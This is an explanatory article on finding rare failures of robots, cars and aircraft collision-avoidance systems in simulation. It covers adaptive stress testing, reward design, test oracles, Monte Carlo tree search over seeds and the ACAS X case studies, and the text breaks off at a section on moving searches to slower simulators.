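# Finding rare failures in robots when the failure criteria are not written in advance

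## What a failure search does and who decides that a run failed

A failure search tests a robot, vehicle or aircraft system in a simulator. A program controls the chance events in the simulation, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the moves of other people and vehicles, and looks for a sequence of them that makes the system fail. Engineers use these searches because a mature system fails rarely and sometimes fatally, so road tests and trial deployments are a slow and dangerous way to learn how it fails. The wider field is called black-box safety validation. "Black box" means that the tester gives the system inputs and observes what it does, without needing a mathematical description of its internal workings. Formal verification, the main alternative, uses such a description and can prove that no failure exists. But it has to consider every possible execution, and Corso, Moss and colleagues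 (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this often makes it difficult to scale to large problems. A failure search can't prove that no failure exists, but it can run on the complete software.

The best-known method is adaptive stress testing (AST). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing. AST assumes that the simulator can already distinguish failures from successes. That assumption is reasonable when a failure means two aircraft coming too close, but it often doesn't hold for a robot that works among people.

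### One robot, one delivery

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) uses a restaurant robot to explain ordinary software tests, in which an engineer chooses the situation in advance. The robot has a wheeled base, laser sensors, a camera and a single arm, and it must drive from the kitchen to Table 3. It must avoid the people and furniture on the way, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, and stop within 0.3 metres of the table. The same task can also illustrate a failure search.

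The system under test is the robot and its software for localisation, obstacle detection, route planning and motor control. The simulator contains both this system and its environment (the floor plan, chairs, diners and physics). A run is one simulated delivery, which starts in the kitchen and ends when the robot reaches the table, collides with something or hits a time limit.

The simulator advances in short time steps, and at each step it randomly draws values such as the error in a laser reading or whether a diner pushes back a chair. These are the disturbances, and each has a likelihood under a model that engineers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. A laser error of two centimetres might be common and one of half a metre very rare. The path is the whole sequence of disturbances and resulting states in a run. Lee and colleagues treat the disturbances as independent from one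 step to the next, given the state, so the likelihood of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances.

A computer draws random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, and the number that starts the generator, called the seed, determines everything it produces. If all the randomness in the simulator comes from this generator, the same seed makes the same diner stand up at the same moment, so the tester can replay a failure exactly. A search can also work by choosing seeds when no other information about the simulation is available. Lee and colleagues tested collision avoidance software that came as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. Their search chose a seed at each step, and each seed produced a disturbance that the search had no access to.

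The failure set, written E, contains all the states that count as failures. For the delivery, it would include every state in which the robot touches a person or moves faster than 0.8 metres per second. Some failures depend on a stretch of time rather than a single moment. For example, a robot may circle a table for four minutes without any one state being wrong. A tester can handle this by adding a clock to the simulator's state, such as the time since the robot last made progress, so that E can include states in which that time is too long.

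### How long random simulation takes

The obvious way to find failures is Monte Carlo simulation: draw the disturbances at random from their model, run the simulator, and repeat. Suppose that a run fails with probability p. Then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this number has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

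because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If one delivery in a million ends in a collision, the tester needs about 3 million runs. At one minute of computing per delivery, that is nearly six years on one computer or three weeks on a hundred, and the expected yield is three failures. After a change to the robot's software the count starts again.

The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from tests without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons the rule that after n operations without a given complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is 3/n. Ten thousand simulated deliveries without a collision are therefore consistent with a collision rate as high as one in 3,300. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would hit someone about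 every seventeen days.

Measuring p takes far more runs than seeing one failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the relative variance of a Monte Carlo estimate from N runs as about 1/(pN) when p is small. The paper is about failures in networks, but the formula holds for any simulator that draws independent runs. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p therefore takes about 100/p runs, which is a hundred million deliveries for the one-in-a-million collision.

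*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) ran roughly 800 million simulations of a car meeting another vehicle at an intersection, to collect a sample of true failures to compare its own method with. The runs took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures across four scenarios, or about one in 160,000 runs. This simulation had two vehicles and ran about 440 times a second. A tester with a heavier simulator or a safer system may find no failures at all. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where a car merges into its lane on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. Monte Carlo testing found no failures there, but AST and a second method, which trains a generative model to produce failures, both found some.

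Random simulation is slow partly because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. A delivery in which the robot passed two centimetres from a diner's foot has no influence on the next draw. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, since a delivery of sixty steps with ten possible disturbances at each step has 10^60 different sequences. A search keeps the near miss and tries variations on it. This requires a measure of how near the miss was, called the miss distance. The next section shows how AST combines the miss distance with the likelihood of the path.

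### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the failure rate

Testers can ask three different things of a simulator, and Corso and colleagues define them separately.

Falsification searches for any sequence of disturbances that ends in E. It needs only a range of permitted disturbances, not their probabilities, and one example is enough to show that the system can fail and how. This suits an engineer early in development who wants to discover failure modes that nobody had thought of. But in many settings, some failure is almost always reachable. Lee and colleagues give the case of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns little about the vehicle from finding it. In the restaurant, if diners may move in any way, a falsifier could make one dive under the robot's wheels.

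The search for the most likely failure path adds the disturbance model and asks which failure needs the least unusual luck. Formally, with x for the sequence of disturbances and p(x) for its likelihood, it looks for

$$\max_{x}\; p(x) \quad \text{such that the run ends in } E.$$

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failures. Instead of a failure caused by a diner diving in front of the robot, it should find one that an engineer can act on, such as a failure caused by someone pushing back a chair just as the laser slightly overestimates the distance. The result depends on the disturbance model, however. If the model makes sudden movements too rare, AST will rank the failures they cause too low.

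Estimating the probability of failure means adding up all the ways to fail, weighted by how likely they are. Corso and colleagues tie this aim to acceptance and certification, which require deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Neither an example of a failure nor the most likely failure path gives this probability. Suppose one robot has a single way to fail, with a probability of one in a million per run, and another has ten thousand separate ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. The second robot's most likely failure is ten times less likely than the first's, but the second robot fails a thousand times as often. When disturbances are continuous, as sensor noise is, the likelihood of a path is a probability density, so it can't be used directly as a probability.

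A related mistake is to treat the share of the search's runs that end in failure as the robot's failure rate, even though the search picked those disturbances because they cause trouble. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* recommends importance sampling to estimate the true rate. The tester draws disturbances from an altered model under which failures are common, then weights each failure by its likelihood under the original model divided by its likelihood under the altered one. If a failure's path is a hundred times more likely under the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The sum of the weights divided by the total number of runs estimates the true probability of failure.

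Estimation can also deliver the other two results, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues. An estimate requires a whole distribution of failures, each of which is an example, and the most likely one can be picked out of them. The reverse doesn't hold, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling* (2024) points to a practical reason. Falsification methods, among which it counts AST, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. However, a tester whose robot still has obvious faults has little use for a precise failure rate and can learn more quickly from a clear example of the most likely fault.

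### The judge

All three aims take E as given, but a rule, a person or a trained model has to decide whether each run failed. Software testers call this judge a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour, given an input to the system. They observe that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had produced no advances that addressed how to check the resulting behaviour. Of the 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, only 56 dealt with cases where no automated oracle is available.

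A failure search is a powerful input generator of this kind. It relies on what *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the "oracle assumption", that an oracle is available, and it can return only the failures that its oracle recognises. If the restaurant robot spills soup on a child and E contains only collisions and speeding, the run counts as a success. The search will then steer away from it, towards runs that come closer to a collision.

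A judge can miss a real failure or flag a normal run as one. A missed failure leaves no trace in the results, while false alarms can dominate them. Suppose the rule marks every approach within 0.3 metres of a person as a failure. The robot comes that close whenever it serves a seated diner, so a normal delivery becomes the most likely "failure" and AST keeps refining it. Random testing would raise the same false alarms, but its runs would be more spread out. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automated repair of robot software, advises benchmark builders to audit for both kinds of error. It also states that such repair could not be measured before then because there was no oracle.

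The severity of the problem depends on what the tester can write down. Barr and colleagues distinguish cases with a full specification, cases with a partial oracle, and cases where a person has to check by hand. All three occur in robotics.

Sometimes a complete criterion exists. Aviation defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A computer can check this at every time step and use the two distances to measure how close a safe run came to failing. AST was developed using this criterion. However, the criterion is complete only for the question of whether two aircraft came too close. It doesn't cover needless alerts in safe encounters, and Lee and colleagues mention that the older collision avoidance system would give many more nuisance alerts as air traffic grew denser.

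More often the tester has a partial criterion. Chur and colleagues list requirements for their robot in a table they call incomplete, including not crashing into people and staying at or below 0.8 metres per second. Their task description adds that the robot must adapt its speed when carrying food or liquids, but the table gives no figure for this, so a robot that takes a corner at 0.79 metres per second with a full bowl of soup still meets every numerical limit in the table.

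Sometimes people recognise a failure only when they see it. A robot may cut between a parent and a small child, or hover behind a diner's shoulder, and a waiter watching the replay would say at once that this is wrong, without being able to state the rule it broke. Corso and colleagues grant that natural language and human preferences are highly expressive ways to define safety. Researchers usually choose formal languages instead, because they are less ambiguous and a computer can evaluate them quickly. A person who watches one-minute replays for eight hours a day gets through 480. At that rate, the 3 million runs in the earlier example would take 25 working years, and even a search that needed only ten thousand would take a month. A program therefore cannot consult people's judgement on every run, even when that judgement is the only definition of failure available.

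The tester starts with a simulator whose disturbances they can control and whatever failure criterion someone can write, then searches for failures using that criterion. To find failures that the criterion misses, people need to judge a limited number of runs. Their judgements can train a failure classifier for a new search. The tester can also judge runs with anomaly detectors or vision-language models, which need fewer labels or none. Whichever method the tester uses, they still have to check the failures it flags and decide when to stop searching.

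## Setting up the simulator and the search objective

To set up adaptive stress testing, a tester decides what the search should maximise, connects the search program to the simulator, chooses which disturbances the program may control, and gives each disturbance a likelihood. Each of these choices affects which failure the search returns.

Let s_t be the state of the simulation at step t and x_t the disturbance at that step, with likelihood p(x_t | s_t). For a run that stops at step t_end, Lee and colleagues define the AST problem as

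$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{t_{\text{end}}-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t_{\text{end}}} \in E.$$

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for finding the most likely failure path. The path shows engineers a failure mode they can fix, and its likelihood is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure path.

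Suppose that a robot receives three random pushes, one per step, and tips over if they sum to at least 3 newtons. The pushes are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of a path is then

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (2\pi)^{-3/2}\, e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2)/2},$$

so the most likely failure path is the one with the smallest sum of squares. For a given total, equal pushes have the smallest sum of squares, which makes the answer (1,1,1). Its density is 0.0142. A single shove, (3,0,0), has a density of 0.0007, lower by a factor of e³, or about 20. AST should therefore return three moderate pushes in a row.

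### Turning the objective into a reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the AST problem has a product and a constraint. Lee and colleagues bridge the gap with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in } E \\ -d & \text{if the run ends outside } E \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a constant of zero or more, and d is the miss distance.

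The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a logarithm increases with its argument, so the path with the largest sum of log-likelihoods also has the largest product of likelihoods. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, but the step only requires it to be increasing.) In the example, the sum is −4.26 for (1,1,1) and −7.26 for (3,0,0). Logarithms also avoid numbers that are too small for a computer to store. When *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* used a trained AST program to test a self-driving truck, the runs had an average log-density of about −2,870, and an ordinary floating-point number can't represent e^−2,870.

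The two rewards for the end of a run take the place of the constraint. A harmless run H usually has a higher likelihood than a failure F, because nothing unusual has to happen in it. For the failure to earn more in total, the rewards must satisfy

$$R_E + d > \log p(H) - \log p(F).$$

In the example, the log-density of a run without pushes is 1.5 higher than that of (1,1,1). If R_E is 0 and the miss distance is the amount by which the pushes fall short of 3, the run without pushes loses 3 points for its miss distance and the failure loses 1.5 for its lower likelihood, so the failure scores higher. But if the tester records the shortfall in units ten times as large, the run without pushes loses only 0.3, and the search will return a harmless run. Setting R_E to 2 corrects this.

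In long runs with many disturbances, the gap in log-likelihood can be far larger, so testers often leave R_E at 0 and add a large fixed penalty to every run without a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A run without a collision received a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

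In theory, every penalty above the threshold leads to the same best path, but the size of the penalty matters if a limited budget stops the search before it finds that path. The truck study trained AST for 300 runs with each of several penalties. With a penalty of 1,000, 72% of the runs ended in a collision and the average log-density was about −2,100. Raising the penalty to 10,000 increased the share of collisions to 96% but lowered the average log-density to about −5,400. A penalty of 5,000 produced fewer collisions than 1,000, so testers probably have to try several values on their own simulator.

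The miss distance only guides the search and isn't part of the AST problem itself. A tester without a suitable measure can replace it with a large constant, but then all harmless runs of equal likelihood get the same reward. The miss distance also has to be large enough that the log-likelihood doesn't outweigh it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan, and they multiplied their miss distance by 100 for this reason.

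The standard reward also does not distinguish a light touch from a crash at full speed. Moss and colleagues wanted severe failures, so they let the miss distance d go below zero as a failure got worse and gave each failure a reward of 100 × (log p − d). This favours failures severe enough for −d to outweigh the negative log p, but it can penalise mild ones. With log p = −200, a mild failure with d = −10 scores −19,000, while a near miss with d = 10 scores −210, because the factor of 100 applies only to failures. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may not suit other problems.

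Stanford AI Lab describes another option, which is to score every run with the same formula, such as the miss distance minus a multiple of the path's probability, and minimise that score. This may be easier to optimise, but the best-scoring run may not be the most likely failure, because the result depends on the multiple.

### Connecting the search to the simulator

The search program needs only three functions from the simulator. Initialize resets the simulator to a fixed starting state. Step applies one disturbance, advances the simulation, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether the new state lies in E, and the miss distance. IsTerminal returns whether the run is over, which happens when the state enters E or the run reaches its maximum number of steps. To test the restaurant robot, the program would call Initialize to put the robot back in the kitchen, then call Step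 repeatedly, each time with a laser error and the diners' movements, until IsTerminal returned true.

Some simulators also let the program read the full state, so it can choose each disturbance to suit the situation. Others hide the state, like the compiled collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested. For these simulators, the researchers pass a seed to Step instead of a disturbance. The simulator seeds its random number generator, draws a disturbance from p(x_t | s_t), updates its hidden state, and returns the same three values as before. Choosing the seeds uniformly at random reproduces ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, and a search improves on this by reusing the seeds that led to high rewards.

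Since the starting state is fixed and every later event follows from the seeds, the sequence of seeds used so far identifies the hidden state. To return to step 40 of a promising run, the program calls Initialize and replays the first 40 seeds. But if the robot's route planner has its own random number generator and seeds it from the clock, the replay will diverge from the original run. A tester can check for this by running the same seeds twice and comparing the final states.

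A drawback of seeds is that similar numbers don't produce similar disturbances. Seed 4,001 may produce a push to the left and seed 4,002 a push to the right, so a program can't make a successful push slightly smaller by adjusting its seed. A single seed also sets every disturbance in a step. In the crossing test, Koren and colleagues found that this tied two pedestrians' movements together, so the search couldn't easily improve one without changing the other. The search also couldn't turn off the sensor noise, since a random draw is almost never exactly zero. In their first scenario, small, unnecessary sensor errors accounted for 60 of the 131 points that the best path lost.

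Moss and colleagues note that "black box" describes the system under test and not necessarily the simulator around it. The simulator has to report the likelihood of each disturbance, so someone must have access to that part of the code. The system they tested took a complete flight plan and returned a complete path, so it didn't work in steps. They had the simulator choose the waypoints one at a time, then run the software once and give the whole reward at the end.

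A simulator may also hide only part of its state. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator made of separate components. Such components may come from different suppliers and have hidden inner workings. The search program had access to the ships' positions and speeds and the rudder commands, and it used a neural network with a memory of earlier observations to compensate for the missing information.

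### Choosing the disturbances

A search can find only failures that the disturbances it controls can cause. Lee and colleagues let AST control how pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction from the collision avoidance system. The sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find a near collision that required a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction. In the truck study, the search controlled only the error in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. In the crossing test, AST controlled six numbers per pedestrian at each step: two for acceleration and four for errors in the measured position and velocity.

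When the disturbance is another person or vehicle, the tester must also decide how directly to control it. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing self-driving cars, addresses the common problem that rewarding collisions can lead other vehicles to make unrealistically aggressive manoeuvres. Sitorus and colleagues describe the same problem in ship testing, where earlier searches that set another ship's accelerations at regular intervals could produce jerky tracks, with the ship constantly steering at the one under test. Their method chooses waypoints instead. It can pick a new waypoint only when the ship reaches the previous one, and each must bring the ship closer to its destination. This makes the tracks more plausible but excludes turning back, which a real ship might do.

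Lee and colleagues drew the aircraft's initial positions and speeds from a statistical model, then kept them fixed during each search. The path's likelihood covers only what happens after this starting state. In one near collision they found, the aircraft started in such an odd position that it was unclear whether real aircraft could get there.

### Where the probabilities come from

The best source is a large set of recordings. Lee and colleagues used a model of pilot behaviour derived from radar data covering all US airspace. Moss and colleagues learned their wind model from weather observations and asked an expert to set the typical distance and direction between waypoints. In the crossing test, Koren and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and left a more realistic model to future work. Their pedestrians, on average, held their course regardless of where the car was.

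The truck study based its noise model on a safety requirement instead of measurements from a sensor. The permitted error grows with distance, so for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. The study argues that a sensor which meets the requirement makes errors no larger than these, so the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. But this argument considers only the size of the errors, not whether they are correlated. The reward adds up a separate log-likelihood for each step, which treats the errors as independent, and the collisions required errors biased to the left. A miscalibrated sensor can err in the same direction at every step, so the model can underestimate the probability of these collisions.

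The failure rate can depend heavily on whether the pushes are independent. In the example, the sum of the three independent pushes has a variance of 3, so it reaches 3 and the robot tips over in about 4.2% of runs. If each push keeps the same distribution but every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 8.4 and the robot tips over in about 15% of runs.

Misjudging the spread of a disturbance changes which failures look most likely. Suppose the tester mistakenly doubles the standard deviation of the third push. The most likely failure path becomes (0.5, 0.5, 2), so an engineer would try to protect the robot from the third push. With the correct standard deviation, that path is less than half as likely as (1, 1, 1). Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with some of their simulated near collisions, in which a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. They considered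 these even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive early warnings of nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

A tester without a full probability model may still know what a normal disturbance looks like and how much it varies. The Mahalanobis distance requires only these two things:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where μ is the expected disturbance and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the components vary and how they vary together. For a single number, M is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. In the crossing test, Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M) as the reward at each step in place of the log-likelihood. For the same kind of test, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give −M. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the true log-density is −M²/2 plus a constant. These formulas can rank the same failures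 differently, as the three-push example shows:

| Reward per step | Total for (1,1,1) | Total for (3,0,0) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −M²/2 | −1.5 | −4.5 | Three moderate pushes |
| −M | −3 | −3 | Tie |
| −log(1 + M) | −2.08 | −1.39 | One hard shove |

The formulas differ in how quickly the reward falls as a disturbance gets larger. With −M²/2, one extreme disturbance lowers the reward far more than several moderate ones, which is appropriate if disturbances are normally distributed. With −log(1 + M), it lowers the reward less, which suits disturbances that are occasionally enormous. Choosing a formula therefore means making an assumption about extreme disturbances, often without data on them. A tester can run the search with two of the formulas to see whether it returns the same failure.

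### Why a path's density is not the probability of failure

The most likely failure path in the example has a density of 0.0142, while the robot fails in 4.2% of runs. A density must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. The probability that all three pushes fall within 0.05 of 1 is about 0.0142 × 0.1³, or 1.4 in 100,000. The density also depends on the units. If the tester measures the pushes in units of ten newtons, the density of the same path rises to 14.2, but the robot still fails in 4.2% of runs.

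Even in fixed units, the density of the most likely failure path is a poor guide to the failure rate. A robot that tipped over only when every push was at least 1 would have the same most likely failure path, with the same density, but would fail in just 0.4% of runs. The upper limit that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer mention therefore applies to single paths, not to the overall failure rate.

The most likely path may not be typical either. Only about 2% of the robot's failures have all three pushes within 0.25 of 1. In most failures, one push is well above the other two.

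Comparing paths of different lengths is harder still, because each extra step multiplies the density by another factor. Suppose the robot also tips over if the first two pushes sum to 3, which ends the run early. The best two-push path, (1.5, 1.5), has a density of 0.0168, so it ranks above (1,1,1), which has a density of 0.0142. Measuring the pushes in units of ten newtons changes these densities to 1.68 and 14.2, which reverses the ranking.

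The choice of units can therefore affect when a search makes the system fail. In newtons, a step without a push adds −0.92 to the total reward, which favours early failures. In units of ten newtons, the same step adds +1.38, which favours later failures. The tester can remove this effect by subtracting the log-density of the most likely disturbance at each step, which leaves −M²/2 for normal disturbances. Steps without a push then add zero to the reward.

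Published densities need the same caution. Lee and colleagues report one near collision after 36 seconds with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and another after 48 seconds with a density about twelve times as high. Their simulator advances once a second, so the longer path has twelve more steps, and the ratio of the densities doesn't show which encounter is more common. The truck study notes a similar mismatch in its results, where the totals for random runs without a collision cover the whole run, while those for AST stop at the collision. In the ship simulator, a step lasts from one waypoint to the next, so even runs of the same duration can have different numbers of steps.

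A tester can avoid the problem by ranking only paths with the same number of steps, or by instead estimating probabilities, which don't depend on the units used. The sum of the first two pushes is at least 3 newtons in 1.7% of runs, and the sum of all three is at least 3 newtons in 4.2%.

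## Choosing and running a search algorithm

The tester needs an algorithm that uses the rewards from earlier simulator runs to choose the next disturbances. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which works even if the search program can set only the simulator's random seeds. Other algorithms need more access to the simulator or more runs, but some can cover many starting situations at once, work with a slow simulator, or find many different failures.

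### Tree search over seeds

The program records the seeds it has tried in a tree. The root is the start of the run, each branch is a seed, and each node stands for the sequence of seeds that leads to it. For the restaurant robot, the root is the robot in the kitchen, and a node three branches down is one version of the first three steps of the delivery. For each node s, the program stores N(s), the number of times it has chosen a seed there. For each seed x it has tried at that node, it stores N(s,x), the number of times it used the seed there, and Q(s,x), the average total reward that followed.

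A run begins at the root, and at each node the program first decides whether to try a new seed. There are so many possible seeds that a program which always drew a new one would never return to a good one, and the search would be no better than random simulation. A rule called progressive widening prevents this. The program adds a new random seed only if the number already tried at the node is below

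$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha}.$$

Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85. A node then has 4 seeds after 10 visits and 26 after 100.

Next, the program picks the seed with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

This is the UCT (upper confidence tree) rule. Its first term favours seeds that have led to high rewards, and its second favours seeds that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 visits to a node, one seed has an average reward of −50 over 20 tries and another has −90 over 2 tries. With c = 100, the scores are −2 and 62, so the program tries the second seed again. With c = 10, they are −45 and −75, so it tries the first. The constant c therefore has to suit the scale of the rewards, and a tester who changes the units of the miss distance may have to change c as well.

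When the run reaches a sequence of seeds that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds a node for it and finishes the run with random seeds. This last part, called a rollout, is ordinary Monte Carlo simulation from that point on. The program then goes back along the part of the path that lies in the tree and updates each seed's average with the total reward q that followed it:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow Q(s,x) + \frac{q - Q(s,x)}{N(s,x)}.$$

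These averages guide the search, but AST looks for the single best path. That path will probably be found during a rollout, and the tree doesn't store rollout seeds. The program therefore keeps a separate copy of the seed sequence with the highest total reward so far and returns it at the end.

After 2,000 runs, the root has about 320 seeds, with an average of about six runs each. If the program spread its visits evenly, the tree would be only about three or four steps deep, and rollouts would choose random seeds for the rest of a 50-step run. The UCT rule concentrates visits on promising branches, so the tree grows deeper there. In theory, the search converges on the best path as the number of runs grows without limit, but after a few thousand runs the tester has only the best path found so far.

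### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X in 100 encounters between two aircraft. They chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision and used 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps for each encounter. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

The researchers sorted these near collisions by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to an instruction, so a pilot told to climb away from another aircraft was by then below it and climbed towards it. In others, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast, which left little time to react. Some pilots flew in the opposite direction to their instruction before obeying it, although ACAS X resolved most of these cases. In the last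 group, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another, as described earlier. Most of the near collisions had several causes.

Lee and colleagues judged many of these situations extremely rare in real flying. A designer could tune ACAS X to intervene earlier in the sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. The search supplied examples for this decision, but the designer still had to weigh how often each situation occurs.

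A test with three aircraft found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, with 1,000 runs each. One pattern among them came from the design of the system. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, using messages that settle which of the two climbs and which descends. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The search found this design fault from simulation alone, which is good evidence that its failures can be meaningful. However, the development team already knew about the fault, so the result is not evidence that the search finds unknown ones.

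The search found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, but that doesn't show that ACAS X was safe in them. The search returns its highest-scoring path whether or not that path contains a failure. When it contains none, there may be no failure to find from that starting position, or the search may have missed one. Lee and colleagues found more near collisions when they gave the search more computing time, so some encounters that looked safe after a short search did contain one. The 18% isn't a failure rate either, partly because the starting positions were unusually dangerous.

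The same experiment compared tree search with Monte Carlo simulation. Both had equal time on the same laptop, which is fairer than an equal number of runs because tree search spends extra time on its calculations. Monte Carlo simulation found no near collision in any of the 100 encounters, even with the longest time allowed. Tree search clearly outperformed random sampling, but the experiment didn't include any other search algorithm.

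### Failures that a baseline system avoids

After updating a robot's software, engineers often want to know what the new version does worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing for this purpose. It runs two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and gives both the same seeds. The reward rises when the tested system fails or comes close to failing, and falls when the baseline does. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both paths. The pair of simulators still takes seeds and returns a single reward, so the same tree search works unchanged.

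Lee and colleagues compared a later prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters, with 3,000 runs each, and kept the ten best paths from every encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision under ACAS X, from 10 encounters. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 paths with a near collision under TCAS, from 22 encounters. They emphasise the 39% increase in paths, but paths from the same encounter may be almost identical, so the number of encounters is probably the better comparison.

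In one of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft were moving towards each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude first. It then strengthened its instruction in the original direction, which brought them back together. Under TCAS, which gave no instruction, the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid needless alerts, and Lee and colleagues note that this can be harmful when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one of the TCAS failures, the pilots' delayed responses turned a series of reversed instructions into an oscillation, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision.

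A differential search can't establish which system is safer overall. As evidence of overall safety, Lee and colleagues cite random simulations of large sets of encounters, the largest with 75 million, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. A failure in only one simulator may also be partly due to chance. Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator. A tester can check this by replaying the exact disturbances from one simulator in the other, if the software allows it.

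### Neural networks for many starting situations

Tree search starts from scratch for each initial situation. A search with the car 30 metres from a pedestrian crossing does not help a search with the car at 31 metres. With five initial variables and ten values for each, a tester would need 100,000 searches to cover every combination.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network, called a policy, that outputs the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training makes disturbances that led to high rewards more likely. Because the network outputs disturbances instead of seeds, it can make a successful push slightly smaller. However, the simulator has to accept disturbances as inputs, and early versions of the method also had to read the simulator's full state.

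*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed the need to read the state by using a recurrent network, which keeps an internal summary of its past inputs. At each step, the network receives the starting situation and the previous disturbance. This is enough because, as with seeds, the starting situation and the history of disturbances determine the current state. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one network on a pedestrian crossing where the car started 26 to 44 metres away at 8 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian's position and speed also varied. The trained network can propose a failure path from any starting situation in those ranges.

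Deep reinforcement learning needs many runs. Each update of their network used at least 1,000, half as many as Lee and colleagues used for an entire two-aircraft encounter. The method is therefore worthwhile when each run takes little computation and the tester cares about a range of starting situations. A trained policy can produce failures very reliably. One that Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA, trained against a version of ACAS X for small drones caused a near collision in 97% of runs.

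Tree search and deep reinforcement learning both learn faster with a miss distance. Go-Explore is an option when no useful miss distance exists. It stores states that earlier runs reached, returns to one and explores from there, so it can make progress without a reward that increases on the way to a failure. AST has also worked without a miss distance, but only with a much more specialised technique, according to *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023).

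### Moving from a fast simulator to a slow one

A detailed simulator that renders camera images and runs the robot's full software may be too slow for thousands of runs. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore searched a fast, simplified simulator first and used the failures they found there as a starting point in the slow one.

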